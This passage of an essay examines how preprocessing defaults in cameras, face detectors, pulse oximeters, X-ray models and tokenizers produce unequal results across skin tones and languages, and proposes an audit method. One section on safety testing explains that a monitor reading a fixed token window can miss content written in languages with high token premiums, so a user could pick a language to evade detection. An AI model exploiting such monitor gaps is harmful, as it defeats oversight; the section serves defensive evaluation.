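One way around the problem is to leave out the face and treat the brightest pixels in the background as white. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of AI image generators, does this to measure skin tones in the generated images.

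*Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) explains that commercial cameras often aim for colours that people find attractive rather than neutral ones. It presents a small learned model, with about 500 parameters, that turns a neutral correction into a preferred one. The test set had 771 phone photos from three cameras. A model like this reproduces the taste of whoever picked the preferred versions. If the pictures they judged included few dark-skinned people, training would do little to make the model handle dark skin well.

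Colour errors can then pass into whatever people make from the photos. *True to Tone?* (2026) tested a process that builds virtual humans from ordinary face photos without colour calibration, and found consistently larger colour errors for darker skin.

### Tuning for skin that viewers like

Tone mapping involves a trade-off like the one in photographic paper, because a curve that spreads the dark tones apart leaves fewer levels for the light ones. Phones can partly avoid this by brightening dark regions separately, but doubling the brightness of a face also doubles the noise in it. Whoever sets the curve has to decide how bright a dark face should be and how much noise is acceptable.

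DXOMARK's *How biases in technology could affect image quality and user satisfaction* describes a study that the company, which tests cameras commercially, ran in Paris. In it, 83 consumers, 30 professional photographers and 10 image quality experts judged photos of 405 scenes. DXOMARK's satisfaction index is 0 if more than half of the viewers reject a photo and 100 if nobody does.

Photos of people with darker skin consistently got lower scores. This held for viewers of every skin tone and level of skill, which makes it unlikely that the result merely reflects light-skinned viewers' preferences. In the worst published example, a phone took a sharp, well-exposed portrait of a light-skinned model, but left a dark-skinned model out of focus and very dark in a photo that scored 4. DXOMARK suspects that the phone failed to detect the dark-skinned model, but could not confirm this.

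Other portraits were too bright or had the wrong white balance. One phone scored 75 for its portrait of a light-skinned person but brightened the whole picture far too much when the subject had darker skin. Another phone adjusted more moderately and satisfied viewers more. A third example had an orange tint, although the same phone got the white balance about right in similar shots.

DXOMARK does not report the size of the average difference, so readers can learn little from the study about a typical photo. But the company also found that phones differed widely on the same scene, which physics cannot explain. It attributes the problems partly to training data and partly to tuning, in which manufacturers "make choices that will prioritize certain use cases over others". Under the test for a value choice, the better phone shows that an alternative existed and served people with dark skin better.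 Outsiders rarely see a manufacturer's list of priorities, so they usually cannot tell whether it gave these people less weight.

Some manufacturers have responded. Borek, Limbocker and Monk mention Google's Real Tone, a set of methods in its Pixel phones for reproducing a broader range of skin tones. The test of six cameras cannot show how well Real Tone works, because the phones were not identified. A direct test would be to photograph the same people with Pixel phones from before and after Google introduced it.

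### One algorithm, eleven camera systems

A face photo that looks bad to a person might still be easy for software to recognise. The US Department of Homeland Security tested this in 2018 with eleven commercial face-capture systems. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) describes how 363 volunteers used them in a controlled environment. One leading algorithm then compared all the photos with earlier photos of the volunteers, so differences in the systems' results had to come from how they took the pictures.

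Volunteers with less reflective skin had longer transactions and lower similarity scores. Skin reflectance predicted these differences better than self-reported race did. The effect was smaller on more accurate systems and almost negligible on the best one.

This is strong evidence that capture matters, because the recognition algorithm and its training data stayed the same. The lighting, the exposure and the software that picks the best frame could all have contributed, and the result does not separate their effects. A lower similarity score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold at which the system rejects people.

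A later test in the same programme, in 2021, did count errors. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that the best systems identified more than 98 percent of people in every group. The median system identified 97 percent of people with lighter skin and 93 percent of those with darker skin.

### Brightness and false matches

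In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured the average brightness of each face, on a scale from 0 to 255, in 127,319 police-style portraits taken indoors with consistent lighting against an 18 percent grey background. They excluded the eyes, lips, nose and the area where men have beards.

They then compared pairs of photos of different people and counted how often two recognition programs, ArcFace and an unnamed commercial one, wrongly matched them. They set each program's threshold so that about one in 10,000 pairs of white men would match by mistake, and used that threshold for everyone. The last two columns of the table cover pairs in which both faces had medium brightness.

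| Group | Average brightness | Photos in the best range | False matches, ArcFace | False matches, commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 188 | 62% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| White women | 191 | 59% | 0.036% | 0.053% |
| Black men | 139 | 24% | 0.037% | 0.003% |
| Black women | 144 | 28% | 0.327% | 0.026% |

False matches became more common when both photos were too dark or too bright, because those images contain less of the variation that distinguishes one face from another. With ArcFace, the false match rate for Black women rose from 0.327 to 0.487 percent when both photos were dark. For white men, it rose from 0.010 to 0.026 percent when both were extremely bright. Recognition worked best when brightness was between 160 and 205, and the police lighting put far more white than Black faces in that range.

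Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the light for each person. This is sensible for a passport booth but would be poor advice for a portrait photographer, because a range of 160 to 205 is close to the average for white faces, and lighting many Black people to reach it would make them look paler than they are.

The study also cannot fully separate exposure from skin tone. A dark photo in the collection might be underexposed, or it might be a well-exposed photo of someone with very dark skin. Photographing the same people at several exposures would distinguish the two.

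Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, used women's photos from the same collection to study the opposite error, in which a program fails to match two photos of the same person. Here white women had the lower similarity scores. A fixed lighting setup had harmed light skin too, by overexposing many of the photos so that parts of the skin were almost pure white and had lost detail.

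When the researchers kept only pairs with nearly equal brightness, matched across the two groups, the gap between white and Black women shrank by up to 46.8 percent. Selecting pairs by how brightness was spread over the face shrank it by up to 57.6 percent. Scores rose in both groups, and more for white women. However, the researchers selected from existing photos, and two pictures with equal brightness may also have been taken closer together in time, which would make them easier to match for reasons other than brightness.

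*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found a different pattern, in which overexposure harmed recognition more for darker skin and underexposure harmed it about equally for everyone. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the photos and the program. The paper also proposes judging exposure from the white of the eye. This measure predicted recognition errors almost as well as measuring exposure from the skin, and it lets software check exposure without treating dark skin as a fault.

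### When the software never finds the face

A face recognition program can only compare faces that a face detector has already found. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two traveller kiosks on 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to get a usable photo of 2 people, and the other failed for 44. Holding age, glasses and head coverings constant, they estimated that the worse kiosk failed for 0.45 percent of people with the lightest skin and 8.03 percent of those with the darkest.

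That kiosk used an old detector from OpenCV, a free software library. The researchers ran the same kind of detector on the better kiosk's photos, and it missed 8.36 percent of the faces. The estimated miss rate was 0.28 percent for the lightest skin and 24.34 percent for the darkest. A newer detector, based on a neural network, missed none of the faces in those photos. On identity photos of the same volunteers, who faced the camera against a grey background without glasses or head coverings, the old detector missed only 0.32 percent.

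The newer detector could find every face in the better kiosk's images, so the camera had recorded enough of each one. But the old detector also found nearly every face in the identity photos, which followed stricter rules on pose, background and headwear. When two steps cause errors in combination, fixing either one can remove most of the inequality, so it makes little sense to ask which is the "real" cause.

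This default is hard to defend because OpenCV can easily run the newer detector too. Developers download OpenCV's Python version more than half a million times a day, and many tutorials still use the old detector. A company that tested the old detector only on controlled identity photos would have seen an error rate below 1 percent, and one that tested it mostly on light-skinned people could have missed how often it failed for others.

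### How much does training data explain?

Many people attribute unequal face recognition mainly to training data with too few dark-skinned faces, and there is good evidence that training matters. *Face Recognition Performance*, a 2012 study, found that training a program only on one racial or age group improved its accuracy for that group. In the JPEG experiments described earlier, a racially balanced training set was associated with a much smaller spread in accuracy.

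But the 2012 study also tested programs that do not learn from examples, and they were less accurate for the same groups as the commercial programs: women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier work in which equal numbers of people and images in the training data did not produce equal accuracy. Skin tone is also difficult to isolate. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that comparisons between Black and white people mix skin tone with face shape and hairstyle.

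I think the disagreement is largely about different errors. For false matches, the recognition program matters most. In Wu and colleagues' data, ArcFace produced 34 times as many false matches for medium-brightness photos of Black women as for those of white men, while the commercial program produced only 2.7 times as many on photos from the same collection. Changing the brightness of the photo pairs raised the false match rate for Black women by only about half. Training data may well explain the difference between the programs, but nobody outside the company knows what the commercial one was trained on.

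The photo matters more when a system misses a face or fails to recognise the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US standards institute, states that failures to match two photos of one person depend strongly on image quality. The homeland security test also suggests this, since the effect of skin reflectance nearly disappeared on the best camera system without any retraining.

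### What a light-to-dark scale leaves out

Comparing results across skin tones requires a way to classify skin tone. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists created to classify how skin reacts to the sun. It originally had four types, all for white people, and later gained two for brown and darker skin. The Monk scale, created by Harvard researcher Ellis Monk, has ten more evenly spread tones. Google has used it in its research.

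Both scales run from light to dark. Thong, Joniak and Xiang, in *Beyond Skin Tone*, argue that this misses hue, which ranges from reddish to yellowish. The three researchers did the work at Sony AI, and they measure skin with a standard colour space in which L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. The hue angle is

h* = arctan(b* / a*),

so a higher angle means yellower skin. A popular alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale, the individual typology angle, is arctan((L* − 50) / b*). It ignores a* entirely. Two people with L* = 65 and b* = 15 both get a typology angle of 45 degrees, even if one has a* = 15 and a hue of 45 degrees, and the other has a* = 7 and a hue of 65.

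Thong and colleagues divided two popular collections of face photos by lightness and hue:

| Collection | Light, reddish | Dark, reddish | Light, yellowish | Dark, yellowish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 photos) | 47.0% | 19.3% | 27.5% | 6.3% |
| FFHQ (70,000 photos) | 52.8% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 4.7% |

An auditor who checked only skin lightness would find that about a third of the faces in FFHQ have dark skin, but would miss that only about one in seven of those faces is yellowish. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced nearly the same proportions. Skin hue also affected classifiers, which were more likely to label people with redder skin as smiling.

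These colour measurements come from photos, so they are affected by the camera's white balance. A camera tuned for warm portraits could move the same face from the reddish group to the yellowish one. But real skin also varies a lot in hue. Sirotin (2022) reports hue angles from 6 to 74 degrees among volunteers at the Department of Homeland Security's test facility.

The choice of measure can change what an audit finds. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, grouped faces by the typology angle and then by lightness and hue, and compared how well a program recognised facial expressions in each group. They suggest that audits based on the typology angle may overlook disparities affecting people with darker skin. Only about 2 percent of the faces in their collection showed dark skin, so their estimates for that group are less certain.

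### X-ray settings and missed diagnoses

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. Skin pigment has practically no effect on an X-ray, although it does affect a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study in which the distribution of grey levels was enough to predict race, without any information about where in the image they appeared. Exposure and image processing help shape that distribution.

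In 2024, Lotter examined how the settings used to take an X-ray contribute to this. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the view was one of the major contributors. In one common view, the patient stands and the beam enters from the back, while in the other it enters from the front, which is usual for patients too ill to stand. If hospitals use the two views at different rates for different racial groups, the view carries information about race.

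It can also lead to missed diagnoses. A model typically gives each picture a score and reports a disease if the score exceeds a threshold. If scores run lower in one view, a single threshold will miss more sick patients in the group more often imaged in that view. When Lotter set a separate threshold for each view, the racial gap in missed diagnoses shrank, according to Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Part of the gap therefore arose because staff took the pictures differently across groups and the default of a single threshold ignored that difference.

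Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether thresholds are a general problem. They built 117 chest X-ray models on nine public image encoders and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. The groups did not differ significantly in any model in how well the scores ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But with one threshold for everybody, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, where the median gap was 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, where it was 6. When a model ranks patients equally well in every group, changing the threshold is more important than getting new training data.

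Changing the picture itself has had less consistent results. Sutariya and Petersen raised local contrast, much as tone mapping does in a phone, but this had no notable effect on how well a model could predict race. Cropping to the lungs made race harder to predict on X-rays from another hospital and barely affected diagnosis, but made no difference on X-rays from the hospital where they had trained the model. Separate thresholds for each view are simpler, and a hospital can use them without knowing a patient's race.

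## How to audit the steps before training

The best-developed precedent for such an audit comes from medicine. A pulse oximeter, the clip that nurses put on a patient's finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. The manufacturer fixes the conversion from light to a percentage long before any patient wears the device. Researchers have measured how the oximeter's errors vary with skin tone, and regulators have written rules for testing it. An audit of an AI system could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

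### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a percentage

The clip shines red and infrared light through the fingertip. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than blood that doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so a small part of the signal rises and falls with the pulse. The device calculates

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

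Skin pigment dims the pulsing and steady parts in the same proportion, so in theory it cancels out.

Manufacturers find the conversion from R to oxygen by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while a laboratory measures the oxygen in their arterial blood. A common textbook approximation of the resulting curve is

oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R,

so an R of 0.5 gives 97.5 percent and an R of 1 gives 85 percent. The volunteers are the reference population for this default. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 review, covers eight published laboratory studies with 438 volunteers and notes that the earlier ones included particularly few people with darker skin.

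In practice, the pigment does not cancel out completely. One likely reason is that the clip's light sources emit a spread of wavelengths. Dark skin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood differs slightly from what the calibration assumes. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that lasers removed the effect in a pilot study of nine darkly and nine lightly pigmented volunteers. Lasers emit a much narrower band, so the result fits this explanation, but 18 people are too few to settle it.

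### How a small bias hides many missed cases

In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from American hospital patients. They counted how often the true oxygen saturation was below 88 percent when the oximeter read between 92 and 96 percent, which seems fairly reassuring. In their main group of patients, this happened in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. They took race from hospital records, so the study could not separate the effect of skin pigment from other differences between the groups.

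Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly. They tested five cheap oximeters that England's health service had sent to people with covid-19, comparing 11,018 readings with paired blood samples from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

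The health service had told people at home to seek help if their blood oxygen reading was 94 percent or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92 percent or lower, the devices missed between 1.2 and 26.9 percent of cases in patients with light skin and between 7.6 and 62.2 percent in patients with dark skin. The miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for patients with dark skin, depending on the device.

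A small bias can make a device read above a threshold much more often while its accuracy stays within the accepted limit. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 91 percent, and readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the device has no bias, about 7 percent of readings will be above 94. If it reads 1.5 points too high, about 23 percent will be. The root mean square error, the usual measure of accuracy, rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points, still within the 3 points that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts.

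In Martin and colleagues' data, too, the rate of missed cases varied consistently with skin tone, but the root mean square error did not. Auditors of an AI system would make the equivalent mistake if they compared average similarity scores or sound quality between groups without checking how many people in each group fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

Some results were better for patients with dark skin. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift made those readings more accurate, and patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms. The choice of device also mattered a lot, since the best one for dark skin missed fewer cases than the worst one for light skin. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can worsen the bias, so the miss rates may differ for people at home.

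### What the FDA asks manufacturers to test

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommended tests on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Testing two people could hardly reveal a gap between groups unless it was very large. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* quotes the agency as saying it did not recommend that such studies "be statistically powered to detect differences" between groups.

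The advice was also voluntary. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested diverse volunteers without mentioning it, but buyers could not have learned this from the summaries.

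A new draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), asks for much more:

- at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired measurements
- at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of the Monk skin tone scale
- at least 40 percent men and 40 percent women in each band
- an instrument reading of skin colour, which must be very dark for at least half of the darkest band

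Without the last point, a manufacturer could fill the darkest band with people who barely belong in it. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) found in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* that a scale based on visual judgement often classified people as darkly pigmented when the instrument did not.

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters was still not final in autumn 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October, to be finished if resources permit. Even the final version will only be a recommendation. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years earlier, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

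Martin and colleagues also consider the draft's definition of equal performance too loose. It would accept a 1.5-point difference in bias across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, yet the devices in their study missed far more cases in dark skin. A limit on missed cases at the thresholds doctors use would protect patients better than a limit on average bias.

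### An audit in five steps

The same approach can work for tokenizers, codecs and cameras:

1. List every default, with its reference population.
2. Run matched content from different groups through each preprocessing step.
3. Swap one step at a time and hold everything else fixed.
4. Measure the effect on the finished model.
5. Record the choice, the alternatives and who decided.

A list for a voice assistant that also accepts photos might begin like this:

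| Step | Default | Reference population | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary from an earlier model | The text that its developer trained it on | The share of each language |
| Telephone codec | 300 to 3,400 hertz | Speakers and listeners in Bell's tests | Whether any of the speakers were women |
| End-of-turn timer | 500 milliseconds of silence | Whoever took part in the company's tests | Whether they included people who stutter |
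| JPEG | Example tables from the standard | Viewers in three European laboratories | Which quality setting the app uses |
| Camera | The phone's exposure and tone curve | The manufacturer's tuning pictures | The range of skin tones |

Such a list requires little besides staff time, and the auditor can use the last column to decide what to ask suppliers. The list can show that a group is missing from a reference population, but not that anyone is harmed as a result. In *TokSuite*, for example, the English-only tokenizer lost the least accuracy.

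Alqahtani and colleagues recommend a similar check before a team reuses a tokenizer. The team would specify its languages, domains, and memory and speed limits, run diagnostics on existing tokenizers, and justify in a report its decision to reuse one, adapt one or train a new one.

### What matched content can reveal

For text, matched content means parallel sentences. For speech, it can mean the same sentences read by different people into the same microphone. An auditor cannot match faces in the same way, but can photograph everyone with the same camera, lighting and background.

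This audit step can show that preprocessing produces unequal results, but usually not why. For example, a token sequence may be longer because the translation is wordy, and a portrait may be noisier because the subject has darker skin or the exposure was poor.

The content also has to resemble what people will send. Roy and colleagues measured how many tokens GPT-4o's tokenizer needs for explanations of programming errors in Bengali, which often include English terms. Short phrases took 1.65 times as many tokens in Bengali as in English on average, but those written mostly in Bengali script took 2.11 times as many. The first figure suits a programming tutor, and the second better suits a service whose users write little English.

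Text is easy to test because a tokenizer always splits a given sentence the same way. The only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences, and an auditor can estimate that uncertainty by repeatedly resampling them, as Somide did.

Tests on people cost far more. An auditor needs about 2,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 percent at the usual significance level. For a difference between 1 and 3 percent, about 760 per group are enough. If an audit with 50 people per group finds no significant gap in such rare errors, it therefore provides almost no evidence that the groups have similar error rates.

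Artificial test signals can save money, but they don't suit every test. The FDA's draft allows simulators for checking pulse rates but considers them unsuitable for checking oxygen readings, because they may not reproduce everything that affects light in a real finger. Synthetic accents and computer-darkened faces have the same weakness, so although they can find faults quickly, a clean result needs to be confirmed with real people.

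### What a swap can reveal

A swap gives better evidence of cause. The auditor replaces one preprocessing step, such as the codec or the front-end of a speech recogniser, and runs the same inputs again. If e is an error rate, the extra harm that the step does to group A is

(e with the step − e without it, for A) − (e with the step − e without it, for B).

The calculation removes any gap that exists both with and without the step, but the result can depend on the scale. Suppose a codec raises the word error rate from 10 to 16 percent for group A and from 5 to 8 percent for group B. Group A's increase is twice as large in percentage points, but both rates rose by 60 percent. Percentage points are usually more informative because they measure the extra errors people encounter, but the auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

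A swap can also make the alternative look worse than it is. The main model learned from the old step's output, so a better replacement may raise errors only because its output is unfamiliar. To test the alternative fairly, the team has to retrain the model or at least adapt it. A new tokenizer always requires one or the other, because a model cannot use tokens it has never learned.

Two steps can also cause errors together, as the old face detector and the uncontrolled photos did at the travellers' kiosks. An auditor who suspects this needs to test all four combinations of the two steps' old and new versions. With ten steps there would be 1,024 combinations, so it is more realistic to test steps one at a time and add pairs only where the auditor has reason to expect an interaction.

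Under the FDA's draft, a manufacturer may not need a new clinical study if a change leaves the light path, the signal processing and the oxygen calculation untouched. An AI company could similarly save work by repeating its audit when it changes the tokenizer or the codec, but skipping it when it only redesigns the app's menus.

### The finished model and the written record

The effect on the finished model matters most to users, but measuring it can take far more time and computing power than the rest of the audit. Meister notes that testing a tokenizer by itself often takes seconds, while training a language model to test its effect can take days or weeks. Small models take less computing power to train, but their results may not predict how a much larger model behaves. It therefore makes sense to screen many alternatives with quick tests and train models only for the most promising.

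For each group, the results should include error rates at the threshold the product will use, as well as averages. If a company later changes the threshold, it has to recalculate these rates, though it can reuse the stored scores.

The written record should contain the chosen default, the rejected alternatives, the results for each group, the rule used to choose the default and the name of the person responsible. It should also contain exact software versions, since a supplier may change a tokenizer or codec without notice. Writing this down takes hours at most. The record matters because the third condition for a value choice concerns the rule by which someone selected the default, and no test of the finished product can recover that rule. That information is still missing for Bell's telephone band, for example. The record does not show whether the choice was good, and a careless team could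 fill in the form without thinking.

### TokEval and the Gini coefficient

TokEval, Meister's free software for testing tokenizers, automates much of this work for text. It measures inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n languages,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²μ),

where cᵢ is the number of tokens per line in language i, and μ is the average of these numbers.

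In the audit of Indian languages described earlier, GPT-4o's tokenizer had token premiums of 1 for English, 1.57 for Hindi and 5.01 for Odia. G can be calculated from these premiums instead of raw counts, because dividing every count by the English count does not change G. The differences between the three languages are 0.57, 4.01 and 3.44, which add up to 8.02. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 16.04. The average premium is 2.527, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 2.527 = 45.48, and G is 0.35.

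The next table compares three tokenizers on these languages, and then adds Santali.

| Tokenizer | Gini for English, Hindi and Odia | Gini with Santali added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Sarvam-30B | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Adding one language reverses the ranking of OpenAI's two tokenizers by Gini coefficient. GPT-4o's tokenizer now scores worse because Odia used to need as many tokens as Santali, and now Santali alone needs that many. Yet no group of speakers is much worse off with the newer tokenizer, and two are much better off. An auditor who published only the Gini coefficient could therefore report an improvement as a decline, so the token counts for each language should always appear beside it.

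The languages chosen for the audit form its reference population, so scores for different sets of languages are not comparable. The coefficient G also does not measure overall length. If a tokenizer doubled the token count of every language, all its users would pay twice as much, but G would stay the same.

Counting tokens per line works only on parallel text. For other text, TokEval can count tokens per byte, but this favours scripts that take many bytes. Suppose a language needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English and 2.5 times as many bytes for the same content. It would then use only 0.6 times as many tokens per byte and appear more efficiently tokenized than English.

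The unit can change a study's conclusion. Using a Gini coefficient calculated per line on parallel text, Meister found that models with more equal tokenizers predicted text worse across 215 languages, but found no significant relationship for the 31 languages in the models' training data. Using one calculated per byte on ordinary web text, Meister found that models with more equal tokenizers predicted those 31 languages better. The per-line version is more trustworthy. The Gini coefficient measures who needs more tokens, and it poorly predicts who gets good answers. The best predictor of performance on the 31 languages was how evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary.

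Those 31 languages use only 11 writing systems, so the experiments are a weaker guide to which TokEval measures matter most for languages in other scripts.

TokEval also runs 16 quick checks for outright faults. They test, for example, whether a tokenizer can restore its input exactly and represent every byte. These checks are worth running before any training. One of Meister's tokenizers lacked part of the byte alphabet, which Meister realised only after training a model with it.

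### Tokenizers that outsiders cannot inspect

TokEval needs a copy of the tokenizer, and some companies do not publish theirs. Somide could examine 11 tokenizers directly but had to check Claude's and Gemini's through the companies' online services, which return only the number of tokens in a text.

That number is enough to calculate a premium, a Gini coefficient or a bill. But outsiders can't tell from it where the tokenizer split the words, which entries its vocabulary contains or how many belong to each script. They also can't swap the tokenizer and retrain the model. They can show, for example, that Amharic costs more than English, but only the company can find out whether another vocabulary would have given better answers in Amharic.

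Formatting tokens can also distort such counts. If the service adds 10 tokens to every request, an English sentence of 25 tokens and its translation of 50 would be counted as 35 and 60, so the premium would seem to be 1.71 instead of 2. Sending many sentences in one request makes the error negligible. The auditor should also record the date and the model's exact name, because the company could replace the tokenizer later and nobody could rerun the old one.

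A provider could remove most of these obstacles without publishing its vocabulary. It could release token counts for a standard parallel text in every language it supports and list the languages in the tokenizer's training data. Roy and colleagues recommend that developers report such figures by language in their model documentation and adjust the advertised context window for each language.

### Checks for alignment and safety teams

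Teams that test model safety can let unequal token counts affect their results by averaging scores per token, as the multilingual sycophancy study did.

Dividing by bytes instead solves this for comparisons of tokenizers on the same text, but not for comparisons across languages. Suppose a model needs 60 bits to encode either a 60-byte English sentence or its 150-byte Hindi translation. It scores 1.0 bits per byte in English and 0.4 in Hindi, which makes it look far better at Hindi, even though it needs 60 bits per sentence in both languages. Researchers should therefore compare tokenizers per byte and languages per parallel sentence.

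Limits on length need a similar check. For each language, a team can measure what share of answers stop because they reach the maximum number of tokens. If 1 percent of English answers and 30 percent of Odia answers end that way, the limit may be cutting off safe and useful conclusions, such as a warning at the end of medical advice.

The problem is more serious for monitoring. Many companies use a second model to check for dangerous requests or actions, and it may read only a fixed number of recent tokens. If the window holds 2,000 tokens and the user's language needs five times as many tokens as English, the monitor receives only as much content as 400 English tokens would carry. A plan the user set out a few messages earlier might already be outside the window, and someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose the language for that reason.

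Splitting a long conversation into pieces and checking them all removes that gap but creates another one. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless pieces, and mistakes on different pieces are independent, a conversation of n pieces gets a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

An innocent conversation has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly flagged if it takes 4 pieces in English, and a 9.5 percent chance if it takes 20 pieces in another language. Innocent speakers of the second language would therefore face suspicion almost five times as often. Lengthening the pieces in proportion to the token premium would fix this if the monitor handles longer pieces equally well. These numbers are invented, but a company could easily measure the real ones by translating a sample of conversations and running its monitor on each version.

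Safety tests with sound and images should include the kind of input people actually send. A team can copy the recordings and pictures it already uses, then pass some recordings through a telephone codec and darken some pictures by one stop. It can compress other pictures as JPEGs, at an ordinary setting to show what most users will experience and at a severe one to show where the system fails. The team should also collect a smaller set with real phones and phone lines, because simulated conditions may not match real ones. The FDA does not rely on simulated fingers to validate the accuracy of pulse oximeters for the same reason.

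Totals can hide changes in individual cases. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful spoken requests in studio quality and 940 over the telephone. It may have stopped refusing 10 requests, or it may have stopped refusing 60 and started refusing 50 others. Many models give slightly different answers each time, so the team should also run the studio recordings twice. If 55 answers change between two identical runs, the changes over the telephone are probably mostly due to chance.

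Harmless requests belong in these tests as well. A model that refuses whenever the sound is poor would pass a test made only of harmful requests, but it would be useless to people with bad connections.

### What European law and biometric standards require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data rules for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must take account of the setting in which people will use the system, and examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The article covers design choices and "data-preparation processing operations", such as labelling and cleaning, but does not mention tokenizers, codecs or camera settings.

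It is debatable how far the article covers these steps. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. The recordings used to train a neural codec plausibly count. The text used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary is a less clear case, because a list of merges is not a parameter in the usual sense. JPEG's tables probably fall outside the definition, since the provider never fitted them to data.

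The rule on test data applies more broadly. If a bank's customers call on ordinary telephone lines, studio recordings do not represent the conditions in which the system will be used very well. A provider that takes the article seriously would therefore test with telephone audio, whether or not a codec counts as data preparation.

The Act's Annex IV comes closest to the last step of the audit. It requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's key design choices, including the reasons for them, the assumptions about the people it is intended for, and what the system optimises. An entry such as "vocabulary reused from an earlier model, not tested in Tamil" would fit there, though nothing in the text requires a provider to consider it.

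Most chatbots are general-purpose products and not high-risk systems in themselves. Their providers have separate duties, including one to tell other developers the maximum input size, such as the context window length. Providers can meet this duty by giving a number of tokens, without stating how much Hindi or Burmese text fits.

The 2024 biometric standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets out how to estimate and report differences in the performance of biometric systems, such as face recognition, between demographic groups. It also covers how to assign people to groups, including by measured traits such as skin tone. It does not set a maximum allowed gap in performance between groups.

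The standard also covers how the system performs, not what causes a gap. A vendor could report that its kiosk fails more often for people with dark skin without finding out whether the camera, the face detector or the matching program is the cause. The standard therefore supports the second and fourth steps of the audit well, but a vendor would swap components only on its own initiative or because a buyer's contract required it.

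### Is this alignment or product quality?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and some people consider preprocessing a core part of it. A model cannot follow a person's wishes if it receives their words in fragments or their speech without its consonants. Preprocessing defaults determine whose input reaches the model intact, before any training on human values begins.

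Others regard all this as ordinary product quality. A fair tokenizer would not stop a model from deceiving its users, and few people work on preventing deception. Companies also have commercial reasons to serve more customers well. OpenAI has already cut the token premium for Hindi sharply, and a business that wants Indian customers has reason to do this without advice from alignment researchers. Alqahtani and colleagues describe a related view, that large models compensate for poor word splitting, so improving the tokenizer is unnecessary. They reject it, partly because longer sequences remain inefficient at any model size.

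The argument from commercial incentives works for large groups of paying customers. It works badly for Santali speakers, whose token premium rose, and worse for patients, who never choose their own oximeter. This establishes that neglect of small groups is a fairness problem, but not that it is an alignment problem, unless every harm an AI product causes counts as one.

The claim that preprocessing determines whose input counts also needs qualifying. Preprocessing limits the information a model receives about a person, but training largely determines how the model uses it. A model can ignore a request that arrives intact, or respond well to a noisy recording.

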